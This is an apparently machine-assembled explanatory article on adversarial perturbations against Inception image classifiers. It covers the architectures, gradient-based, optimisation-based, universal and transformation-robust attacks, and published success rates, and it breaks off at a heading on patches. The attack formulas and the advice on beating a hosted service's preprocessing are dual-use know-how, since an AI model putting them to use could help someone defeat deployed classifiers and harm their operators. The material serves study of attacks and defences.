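# Adversarial perturbations against Inception image classifiers, and how a hosted service can defend itself

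## What is an Inception classifier, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

Inception is a family of convolutional neural networks that assign labels to photographs. Google researchers introduced the first member, GoogLeNet (also known as Inception-v1), in 2014, and over the next two years added Inception-v2, Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and the Inception-ResNet networks. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed so that a classifier gives the image a wrong label. The change can be too faint for a person to notice, and it can work even on a classifier that the attacker reaches only through a web service. Christian Szegedy, first author of the main Inception papers, was also first author of the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples. Researchers studying attacks soon adopted Inception networks as standard test subjects.

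### From pixels to a label

A program represents a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Inception-v3 and its successors take images of 299 by 299 pixels, so each image contains 268,203 numbers. The classifier is a long formula that turns those numbers into scores, one for each label on a fixed list.

Most of the formula consists of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights (a filter), say 3 by 3, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values underneath at each position. Training sets the weights; nobody designs them by hand. Each layer applies many filters to the output of the layer before, and every so often the network shrinks the grid. In Inception-v3 the 299×299 image becomes a 35×35 grid with a few hundred values at each position, then a 17×17 grid, then an 8×8 grid with 2,048 values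 at each position. The network averages over the 64 positions that remain, and a last layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 raw scores, the logits. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(z_i)}$$

The network's answer is the label with the highest probability. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a label whose logit is 5 higher than another's is about 148 times as probable, so a high probability doesn't require a large lead in the logits.

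The 1,000 labels come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. It had over 3 million images in more than 5,000 categories in 2009, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Nearly everyone in this field uses the 2012 subset from the annual contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The subset has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, by ImageNet's count, plus 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Researchers report top-1 error (how often the highest-scoring label is wrong) and top-5 error (how often the right label is missing from the five highest).

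Some of the classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, so changing the label from husky to Eskimo dog counts as a full success. Similar classes help a targeted attack much less, because it has to produce one particular wrong label.

### The Inception block and what came after it

A network with more filters is usually more accurate, but doubling the filters in every layer quadruples the computation. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) designed the Inception block in *Going deeper with convolutions* to make a network larger without that much extra computation. The block applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters to the same input in parallel, along with a pooling path that keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. It joins the outputs into one stack, so the next layer receives both fine detail and larger shapes.

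The first such block in GoogLeNet receives 192 values at each position of a 28×28 grid. Its 1×1 path outputs 64 values, the 3×3 path 128, the 5×5 path 32 and the pooling path 32, for a total of 256. 1×1 convolutions before the larger filters reduce the number of weights. A 5×5 filter layer applied directly to the 192 values would need 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. GoogLeNet first reduces the 192 values to 16, so the 5×5 path needs 192 × 16 + 25 × 16 × 32 = 15,872 weights, about a tenth as many.

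GoogLeNet stacks nine of these blocks, is 22 layers deep and takes a 224×224 image. It won the 2014 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 6.67%, but that result used seven networks that each processed 144 crops of every image. One network with one crop had a top-5 error of 10.07%, which is the more relevant number for a service that can't run 1,008 evaluations per upload. To send a stronger training signal to the early layers, the designers attached two auxiliary classifiers, small side networks that predict the label from the middle of the main one. Each auxiliary classifier's loss (the measure of error that training pushes down) had a weight of 0.3. The designers removed both classifiers after training.

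A year later Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, reworked most of this to get Inception-v3. Mainly, they factorised the large filters, replacing each with a sequence of smaller ones that covers the same area. Two 3×3 convolutions in a row cover a 5×5 patch with 18 weights instead of 25, or 28% fewer. On the 17×17 grid they replaced each 7×7 filter with a 1×7 followed by a 7×1, which takes 14 weights instead of 49.

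Szegedy and colleagues also found that the auxiliary classifiers don't have the effect supposed in the 2014 paper. Networks with and without them trained almost identically until late in training, when those with the classifiers did slightly better. They concluded that the classifiers act as regularisers, which keep a network from fitting its training images too closely, and kept one of the two classifiers.

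Inception-v3 also uses label smoothing, which changes the target probabilities in training. Normally the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest, which a softmax can only approach by pushing one logit ever further above the others. Inception-v3 mixes in a uniform distribution with weight 0.1, so the target is 0.9001 for the correct label and 0.0001 for each of the other 999. This reduced error by about 0.2 percentage points.

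*Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues, 2016) introduced Inception-v4, a larger and more uniform version of Inception-v3, and Inception-ResNet-v2, which requires about as much computation as Inception-v4 but uses residual connections. A block with a residual connection computes a correction and adds it to its input, whereas an ordinary Inception block replaces its input. Very wide versions of the residual networks collapsed in training until the designers multiplied the corrections by a factor between 0.1 and 0.3 before adding them. Residual connections made training much faster but did little for final accuracy, which seemed to depend mainly on model size.

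| Network | Input | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 224×224 | 5 to 7 million | 1.5 billion | 29% | 10.07% |
| Inception-v3 (2015) | 299×299 | under 25 million | about 5 billion | 21.2% | 5.6% |
| Inception-v4 (2016) | 299×299 | not stated | not stated | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (2016) | 299×299 | not stated | not stated | 19.9% | 4.9% |

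All the error rates are listed as being for one network and one crop per image, though GoogLeNet's top-5 error of 9.2% in the 2015 paper is probably the ten-crop result (9.15%) in the wrong place. The 2015 paper also lists 5 million parameters for GoogLeNet, but the layer-by-layer counts in the 2014 paper add up to about 6.8 million. The figures for the three later networks leave out roughly 1,700 validation images with poor annotations, which lowers their top-1 error by 0.2 or 0.3 points. The name "Inception-v2" means an early stage of Inception-v3 in the 2015 paper, but in the 2016 paper it means GoogLeNet with batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values during training).

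Inception networks are old, but researchers still use them. *Deep Learning galaxy cluster's structural parameters from Weak Lensing observations* (2026) adapts Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 to astronomical data. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), lists the Fréchet Inception Distance as a current image-quality measure. This measure compares two sets of images using the internal features of an Inception network. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of attacks by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), includes Inception-v3 among its eight undefended target networks. These are all research uses, and it is unclear how many commercial services still run an Inception network.

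### The adversarial example as an optimisation problem

The original definition comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Take an image $x$ with $m$ values, rescaled from 0–255 to the range 0 to 1, a classifier $f$, and a label $l$ that $f$ does not give to $x$. The task is to find the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

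The last condition keeps the result a valid image. The problem can't feasibly be solved exactly for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues used an approximate search, which found a close adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, classified every one of a set of assorted, slightly altered photographs as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps (assuming the paper uses the same root-mean-square measure there as in its experiments on handwritten digits). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes such differences on ImageNet as indistinguishable to the human eye.

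Whether a perturbation fools these networks depends on its direction, and a change in a random direction almost never works. In the digit experiments, computed perturbations with an average size of 0.058 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero, while random Gaussian noise of size 0.3, five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of images.

Recent work mostly turns the problem around. Instead of looking for the smallest change that works, the attacker fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and looks for the most damaging change within it. In the notation of Wang and colleagues:

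$$x^{adv}=\underset{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p(y\mid x')$, which grows as the probability of the true label falls. For a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the loss for the chosen wrong label instead. (With the model's weights in hand, an attacker can find good directions from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value.)

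A higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label, and an image still counts as an adversarial example if the attack fails. The attack success rate therefore measures the share of adversarial examples that the model mislabels or, in a targeted attack, gives the chosen label. The usual untargeted formula also counts images that the model would have mislabeled without the attack, so a success rate means little without the model's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images).

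### How big is a budget of 16/255?

The subscript $p$ in the formula stands for the choice of norm, the way of measuring the perturbation's size. For a perturbation $\delta$ with components $\delta_i$, the two that matter most here are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The L2 norm combines all the changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to all of them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also covers L0, the number of values that change.

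Budgets in this literature are mostly L∞, written as a fraction of 255. Under a budget of 4/255, a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 124 to 132, a shift of at most 1.6% of the full range. In an example from Guo and colleagues at this budget, VGG-19, a convolutional network of GoogLeNet's generation, correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence but mislabels it after a change they call imperceptible. Under 16/255, the same grey value can become anything from 112 to 144, a shift of at most 6.3% of the range. Patches of 112 and 144 are easy to tell apart side by side, but fine noise within this budget, spread over a photograph, tends to vanish in foliage or fur and to show as grain in a clear sky.

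The same budgets can also be measured with the L2 norm. If all 268,203 values of a 299×299 image change by the full 4/255, the perturbation has an L2 size of about 8.1, the same as turning 22 pixels from pure black to pure white. At 16/255, the L2 size is about 32.5, equivalent to turning about 352 pixels from black to white. Neither norm tracks human perception well. For example, nobody would notice a whole photograph moving one pixel to the left, but that change would exceed any of these budgets.

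### The route through a hosted classifier

So far, the attacker has directly chosen the numbers that enter the network. A hosted classifier runs on the operator's server and accepts only images, so the attacker chooses a file instead, and that file goes through several processing steps before the network receives its input.

First the user uploads a picture, typically as a JPEG or PNG, and the server decodes it into whole numbers from 0 to 255. This limits the attacker a little, because no value can change by less than 1/255 of the full range. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) notes that rounding to 8 bits can be enough to spoil a perturbation that an attacker has made as small as possible. Saving a picture as a JPEG also discards fine detail, so a PNG preserves a perturbation more exactly.

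Next the server resizes or crops the picture to the network's input size. A 1200×900 photograph has about 12 pixels for every one in a 299×299 input, and how those 12 combine depends on the interpolation method, which the attacker may not know. Someone who uploads a 299×299 image may avoid this step. The server then rescales the values, runs the network and computes the softmax. Finally it returns all 1,000 probabilities, a shorter list such as the top five, or just one label. The operator chooses which to return, and that choice determines how much an attacker learns from each upload.

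### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with the weights can carry out a white-box attack by running the model privately, computing its gradients and testing as many candidates as time allows before uploading anything. Google released trained Inception models under an open licence, so if a hosted service runs one of them unmodified, anyone can download its weights, however secure the server is.

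Even if the weights are private, the attacker may still be able to send queries and read the answers. Kurakin and colleagues call this "black box with probing". Wang and colleagues call an attack "score-based" if it uses the returned scores and "decision-based" if it uses only the label.

An attacker who can't see the classifier's weights or send it test queries has to compute the perturbation on another network, the surrogate model, and hope that it also fools the target classifier. This is called a transfer attack. The operator gets no warning, because the finished image may be the only one the attacker uploads.

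Real cases can fall in between. Guo and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights. If an operator retrains a public Inception-v3 on a private list of product categories, an attacker who guesses the starting model would be in roughly this position.

### The 1,000 images behind most of the numbers

Most results on Inception networks come from one small set of images. In 2017 Google Brain organised a contest between attacks and defences at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, and wanted images that no contestant's model had trained on. The organisers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave contestants 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final scoring. Later papers call the development images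 the ImageNet-compatible dataset, and IEEE DataPort's *NIPS 2017* page still lists them. Each image is 299 by 299 pixels and comes with a true label and a target label for targeted attacks.

Because a classifier proposed the labels and people then confirmed them, the set probably leans towards pictures that are easy to classify, and clean accuracy on it should be higher than on ImageNet's own validation images. This makes the set useful for studying attacks, since few images are misclassified before they are perturbed, but it is easier than the uploads a real service receives.

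The contest drew its L∞ budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. Later work settled on 16/255, which Wang and colleagues describe as common practice. Most papers therefore report success rates at the largest of the four budgets, and an attacker who needs the change to stay invisible on a plain background would succeed less often. The sample is also only 1,000 images, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Comparing two attacks on the same images is somewhat more precise, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one attack is better.

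## How is a perturbation computed when the attacker has the model?

An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, where $J$ is the loss for image $x$ and label $y$. Backpropagation computes all 268,203 entries in one backward pass through the network. The attacker then keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights and lower it. Researchers developed the main methods for doing this between 2014 and 2017 and tested most of them on an Inception network.

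### One step in the worst direction

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy described the cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label. The attack computes a single gradient and keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value in the image moves by the full budget $\varepsilon$, up if that raises the loss and down if it doesn't.

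The formula comes from treating the loss as linear. A perturbation $\eta$ then raises the loss by $\sum_i g_i\eta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$. Each term involves only one value, so the attacker can maximise each separately by setting $\eta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the limit on each change. This perturbation is optimal within that limit if the loss really is linear.

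Linearity also explains why such small changes are enough. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ values, and the weights have average size $m$, then moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score raises it by $\varepsilon mn$. This increase grows with $n$, but the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$.

Suppose that all 268,203 weights of such a score have size 0.001. Moving each value by 2/255 in the worst direction shifts the score by 268,203 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 2.1, although each value contributes less than 0.00001. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is √268,203 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 0.004. The two perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 sizes, but the first has about 518 times the effect. If the score is the difference between two logits, a shift of 2.1 changes the ratio of the two probabilities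 by a factor of about 8.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tests a truly linear model, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. A perturbation with a budget of 0.25 (about 64/255) raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. The digit images have only 784 values each and are nearly pure black and white, so they stay readable under a much larger change than a photograph would. For GoogLeNet, the same paper shows a changed label at a budget of 0.007, the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's own rescaling.

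GoogLeNet isn't linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that it is linear enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make networks easy to train. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found some support for this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. On two sets of small images, they followed the straight line from each original to its adversarial version. The logit of the target label changed almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9.

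On ImageNet, the linear approximation breaks down when the perturbation is large. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported a top-1 error of 63% to 69% for the fast gradient sign method at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Inception-v3's error on clean images was about 22%, so the attack added between 40 and 50 points. If the score were linear, it would have shifted 16 times as far at 32/255 as at 2/255, yet the error stayed within a six-point range. The gradient at the original image predicts the score well only close to that image, and a single large step goes beyond that region.

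In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) also tested still larger budgets. Inception-v3's accuracy stayed roughly level up to 32/255, then declined slowly to nearly zero at 128/255. People can't recognise the pictures at 128/255 either, so we can't learn much about the network from its errors there.

### Choosing a label and taking smaller steps

The fast gradient sign method pushes the image away from its true label without regard to where it ends up, which on ImageNet is often a very similar class. The one-step least-likely-class method instead moves the image towards the label that the network considers least probable, $y_{LL}=\arg\min_y p(y\mid x)$:

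$$x^{adv}=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y_{LL})\big)$$

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the chosen label. The least likely label is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack can make the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane. The attacker also doesn't need to know the true label.

To get round the failure of the linear approximation, Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single long step with many short ones and recomputed the gradient after each. This is the basic iterative method:

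$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{N+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_N+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_N,y)\big)\big\}$$

After each step, the clipping function limits each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original image and to the range 0 to 255. The step size $\alpha$ was one brightness level, and the number of steps was the smaller of $\varepsilon+4$ and $1.25\,\varepsilon$. This takes 5 gradient computations for a budget of 4/255 and 20 for 16/255. Replacing $+\alpha$ with $-\alpha$ and $y$ with $y_{LL}$ gives the iterative least-likely-class method.

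The table shows how often an ordinarily trained Inception-v3 still gave the right label, according to Kurakin and colleagues. Its accuracy on the clean images was about 78%.

| Method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

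Kurakin and colleagues summarise the last row by saying that the method causes errors in more than 99% of cases. That is true at 16/255, but at 2/255 the network still labelled nearly a quarter of the images correctly. The figures also count any wrong label as a success, even though the method aims for a particular one, so they don't show how often the network assigned the target label.

The middle row is odd because causing any error should be easier than reaching a chosen label, yet taking 20 steps away from the true label did barely better than taking one step towards the least likely one. The basic method reduced top-five accuracy more, leaving the right label among the top five for only 28.8% of images at 16/255, compared with 57.2% for the one-step method. About a quarter of the images still kept their correct label, which later results from Carlini and Wagner suggest was due to a weakness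 in the method rather than unusual resistance in the images.

Any method that climbs step by step may stop at a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss although a much higher loss exists elsewhere within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, examined how serious this is. Their version, projected gradient descent, is

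$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest allowed point. For an L∞ budget, that projection is the same clipping as before. What changes is the start: the search begins at a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from many such points and keep the best result.

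Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several small images. The searches ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, but at very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will find much better maxima. If so, projected gradient descent is a reasonable substitute for all such attacks when someone tests a defence. Isolated higher maxima could still exist that gradient searches rarely reach. The images were also only handwritten digits and 32×32 photographs. A 299×299 image has about 87 times as many values as one of those photographs, so the result may not carry over unchanged to an Inception network.

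Later variants add momentum or random resizing to these steps, mainly to help a perturbation work on networks other than the one used to compute it.

### The smallest change that works

All of these methods spend a budget that the attacker sets in advance. Carlini and Wagner went back to the original problem of finding the smallest change that produces a given label. They wanted a demanding test for a defence called defensive distillation, which had held up against earlier attacks. An optimiser can't easily handle the requirement "the label must be $t$", so they turned it into a penalty:

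$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_p+c\cdot f(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit for label $i$. The function $f$ measures how far the target label's logit is below the highest logit among the other labels, so it falls to zero when the two are equal. With $\kappa=0$, increasing the target's lead beyond that point doesn't reduce $f$ any further, so the search concentrates on shrinking the perturbation. With a larger $\kappa$, the search continues until the target leads by that margin, which requires more distortion. An attacker who expects a server to resize or recompress the upload would probably want some margin.

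Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of $f$. With random target labels on handwritten digits, the version built on cross-entropy, the usual loss, needed an average L2 distortion of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the one built on logits. They attributed such gaps to the weight $c$, which has to balance the two terms throughout the search. Logits change at a steadier rate than softmax probabilities, which barely change near zero and then rise steeply. With softmax, a $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on.

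The attack keeps every value between 0 and 1 by expressing the new image as $\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)$, which stays in that range for any $w$, and searching over $w$. It uses the smallest $c$ that still succeeds. In the comparison of the seven functions, finding that $c$ took 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or up to 200,000 gradients for one image, though most searches had nearly settled within the first 1,000 steps of a round.

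The L∞ version needs another modification, because a penalty on the largest change acts on only one value at a time. The optimiser reduces that value, another becomes the largest, and the search goes back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fell below it.

They tested the attacks on 1,000 images that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, and reran the older methods for comparison. The table gives the largest change to any pixel value, averaged over the images, on a scale of 0 to 1, where one brightness step is about 0.004. The success rate is in brackets. For the easiest target, they tried 100 random labels per image and kept the best result.

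| Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |

When the attacker could choose among 100 labels, even a single gradient step fooled the network on every image, with a change of about one brightness level. The images that survived the basic iterative method at 16/255 therefore probably weren't robust, and the attack failed because moving directly away from the true label works poorly for some images. When the attacker wants one particular label, a single step is almost useless, and the iterative methods are needed.

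The best-known claim from this experiment is that changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value can make Inception-v3 give a wrong label. This bit is the value's last binary digit, so flipping it turns 128 into 129 or 129 into 128, which nobody can see. The first column of the table fits this claim. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also makes a stronger claim, that such flips can produce any desired label. The averages in the other two columns, about 1.5 and 2.5 brightness steps, don't support it, because flipping the last bit changes a value by only one step. Such flips may well be enough for some images and some labels, but the average image with a randomly chosen label needed a larger change.

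Measured by L2, the perturbations were smaller still, averaging 0.32 for the easiest target, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the hardest. Changing about 6,700 of the image's 268,203 values by one brightness step each would give an L2 size of 0.32. DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary between labels, needed an L2 perturbation of 0.91 for an untargeted attack. A third version of the attack, which measures size by the number of altered pixels, needed to change 48 of the 89,401 pixels for the easiest target and 410 for a random one.

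Carlini and Wagner rounded every pixel value to a whole brightness level. When rounding made the attack fail, they changed one value at a time until it worked again, so their success rates apply to valid 8-bit images. Their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image, which is no obstacle for someone preparing a single upload at home.

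### One perturbation for every image

So far, each new photograph requires a new computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one fixed perturbation $v$ could change the label of most photographs. With $\hat k(x)$ for the network's label, they looked for a $v$ that satisfies

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

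where $\xi$ is the budget and $1-\delta$ is the share of images to be fooled.

The algorithm starts with a perturbation $v=0$ and goes through a set of training images. If the current $v$ already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would do so, adds that to $v$, and shrinks $v$ if it exceeds the budget. It repeats this process over the whole set until $v$ fools the classifier on the desired share of the images.

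With 10,000 training images and an L∞ budget of 10/255, the perturbation for GoogLeNet changed the label of 78.9% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, none of which the algorithm had used. With an L2 budget of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale, about 4% of an average image's L2 norm, it changed 82.0%. For the other five networks, the L∞ results ranged from 77.8% (VGG-19) to 93.7% (VGG-F, a small, fast network). These figures are fooling ratios, which count every changed label, even if the change corrects a mistake, so they aren't quite comparable with the error rates above.

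The attacker needs little data. A perturbation computed from 500 images, one for every two classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The method in *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) uses no images. It searches for a pattern that produces the strongest possible responses inside the network. For GoogLeNet, it measures these responses at the outputs of the Inception blocks and of the convolutional layers outside them. The resulting pattern changed 56.44% of GoogLeNet's labels on the validation images.

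The new labels aren't spread evenly. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues charted which label most images of each class moved to, GoogLeNet's classes fell into separate groups, and nearly every class within a group moved to the same label. The researchers hadn't chosen these dominant labels, but suspect that the labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so adding a fixed perturbation tends to move an image into one of those regions. Many different perturbations work. Processing the training images in a different order produced a new one that had almost no overlap with the others.

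*Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) later reported that GoogLeNet was the least sensitive of the tested networks to universal perturbations that add a fixed pattern to the pixels. Combining the pattern with a slight spatial distortion of the image raised the fooling rate.

The pattern is convenient for attacking a hosted service because it only has to be computed once. Anyone can then add it to any picture without the model, a gradient or any knowledge of machine learning. It also keeps part of its effect on other networks. A pattern computed on VGG-16 changed GoogLeNet's labels for 56.5% of images.

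### What happens when a camera takes the picture

All of these results assume that the exact pixel values reach the network. To see what happens when they don't, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images side by side on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone, in normal indoor light and roughly straight on. Software used QR codes in the corners to straighten and crop each picture, and the researchers then ran Inception-v3 on the crops. They had not tried to make the perturbations survive printing and photographing.

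Each combination of method and budget used 102 randomly chosen images. The table gives the share that the network labelled correctly. The last column gives the destruction rate: of the images that fooled the network in digital form, the share it labelled correctly in the photograph.

| Method and budget | Clean, photographed | Adversarial, digital | Adversarial, photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
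| Fast gradient sign, 16/255 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Fast gradient sign, 4/255 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Basic iterative, 16/255 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative, 4/255 | 63.7% | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
| Iterative least-likely class, 16/255 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Iterative least-likely class, 4/255 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

With so few images, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, and the clean accuracies vary a good deal just because each row uses a different sample. These variations are much too small to affect the main pattern, which is that the strongest attack on digital images was the weakest once the images were printed and photographed. At 4/255, the network classified photographs of the iterative least-likely-class images about as accurately as photographs of clean ones, while the crude one-step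 method at 16/255 lost almost none of its effect.

Kurakin and colleagues explained this by suggesting that iterative methods find subtle patterns in which many exact pixel values work together, and that printing and photographing disturb those values. A second run, which supports the explanation, used only images that had fooled the network confidently in digital form, as a sensible attacker would. The network then classified 5.1% of the photographs correctly for the fast gradient sign method at 16/255. For the iterative least-likely-class method it classified 87.5% correctly, more than with randomly chosen images, so the perturbations that fooled the network most confidently in digital form seem to have been the most fragile.

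"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" also reports tests of simpler alterations on 1,000 images, with perturbations limited to 16/255. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful fast and basic iterative attacks, and fewer than 20% of the iterative least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks, but no alteration undid all of them. The JPEG result matters for a hosted classifier because many uploads are JPEG-compressed even when no camera is involved.

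### Optimising over random transformations

The perturbations in the printed-photo experiment were fragile partly because nothing in their computation rewarded sturdiness. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, added that reward. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, starts from a collection $T$ of things that might happen to the image on its way to the network, such as rotation, rescaling, a change in lighting or camera noise. It then looks for an image $x'$ that does well on average across the whole collection:

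$$\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the target label $y_t$ after a random transformation $t$. The second limits the average visible difference $d$ from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers measured $d$ in a colour space whose distances roughly match the differences people perceive. At each step, the method draws new transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the gradients.

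"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested flat images by perturbing each of the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images toward a random target label, then applying 1,000 new random transformations to each perturbed image. Inception-v3 gave these images the target label 96.4% of the time on average and the true label 0.9% of the time. It labelled the unaltered images correctly 70.0% of the time under the same transformations.

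Solid objects are harder because turning the object hides some of its surface and distorts the rest. Athalye and colleagues treated rendering a 3D model as one more transformation. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface pattern, plus a constant, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the pattern. They tried 20 random targets on each of 10 objects, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi. Across simulated views, Inception-v3's output was the target label 83.4% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely and was much lower for some pairs of object and target.

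They then added camera noise and the printer's colour errors to the collection of transformations, and had two of the objects 3D-printed in colour. One was a turtle with "rifle" as its randomly chosen target. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, Inception-v3 classified it as a rifle in 82, as something else wrong in 16 and as a turtle in 2. The other was a baseball with "espresso" as its target, which was classified as espresso in 59 photographs, as something else wrong in 31 and as a baseball in 10. Inception-v3 classified unperturbed prints of both objects correctly every time.

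The experiment tested only two objects, and the gap between their results suggests that success depends a lot on the object and the target. Still, it showed that a perturbation can survive changes of viewpoint. Earlier work had found that standard adversarial examples often stop working after minor transformations. This reassured some readers about real systems, but it applies only to attackers who ignore those transformations when computing the perturbation.

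A perturbation that has to survive a wider range of transformations must be larger, which makes it easier to see. By the researchers' measure, the average change per pixel was about 100 times as large for the 3D models as for the flat images. A hosted classifier that accepts files puts them through a much narrower range of transformations, perhaps some resizing and recompression. An attacker who can guess those steps could include them in $T$, and would probably need a much smaller change than the turtle did.

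### Patches

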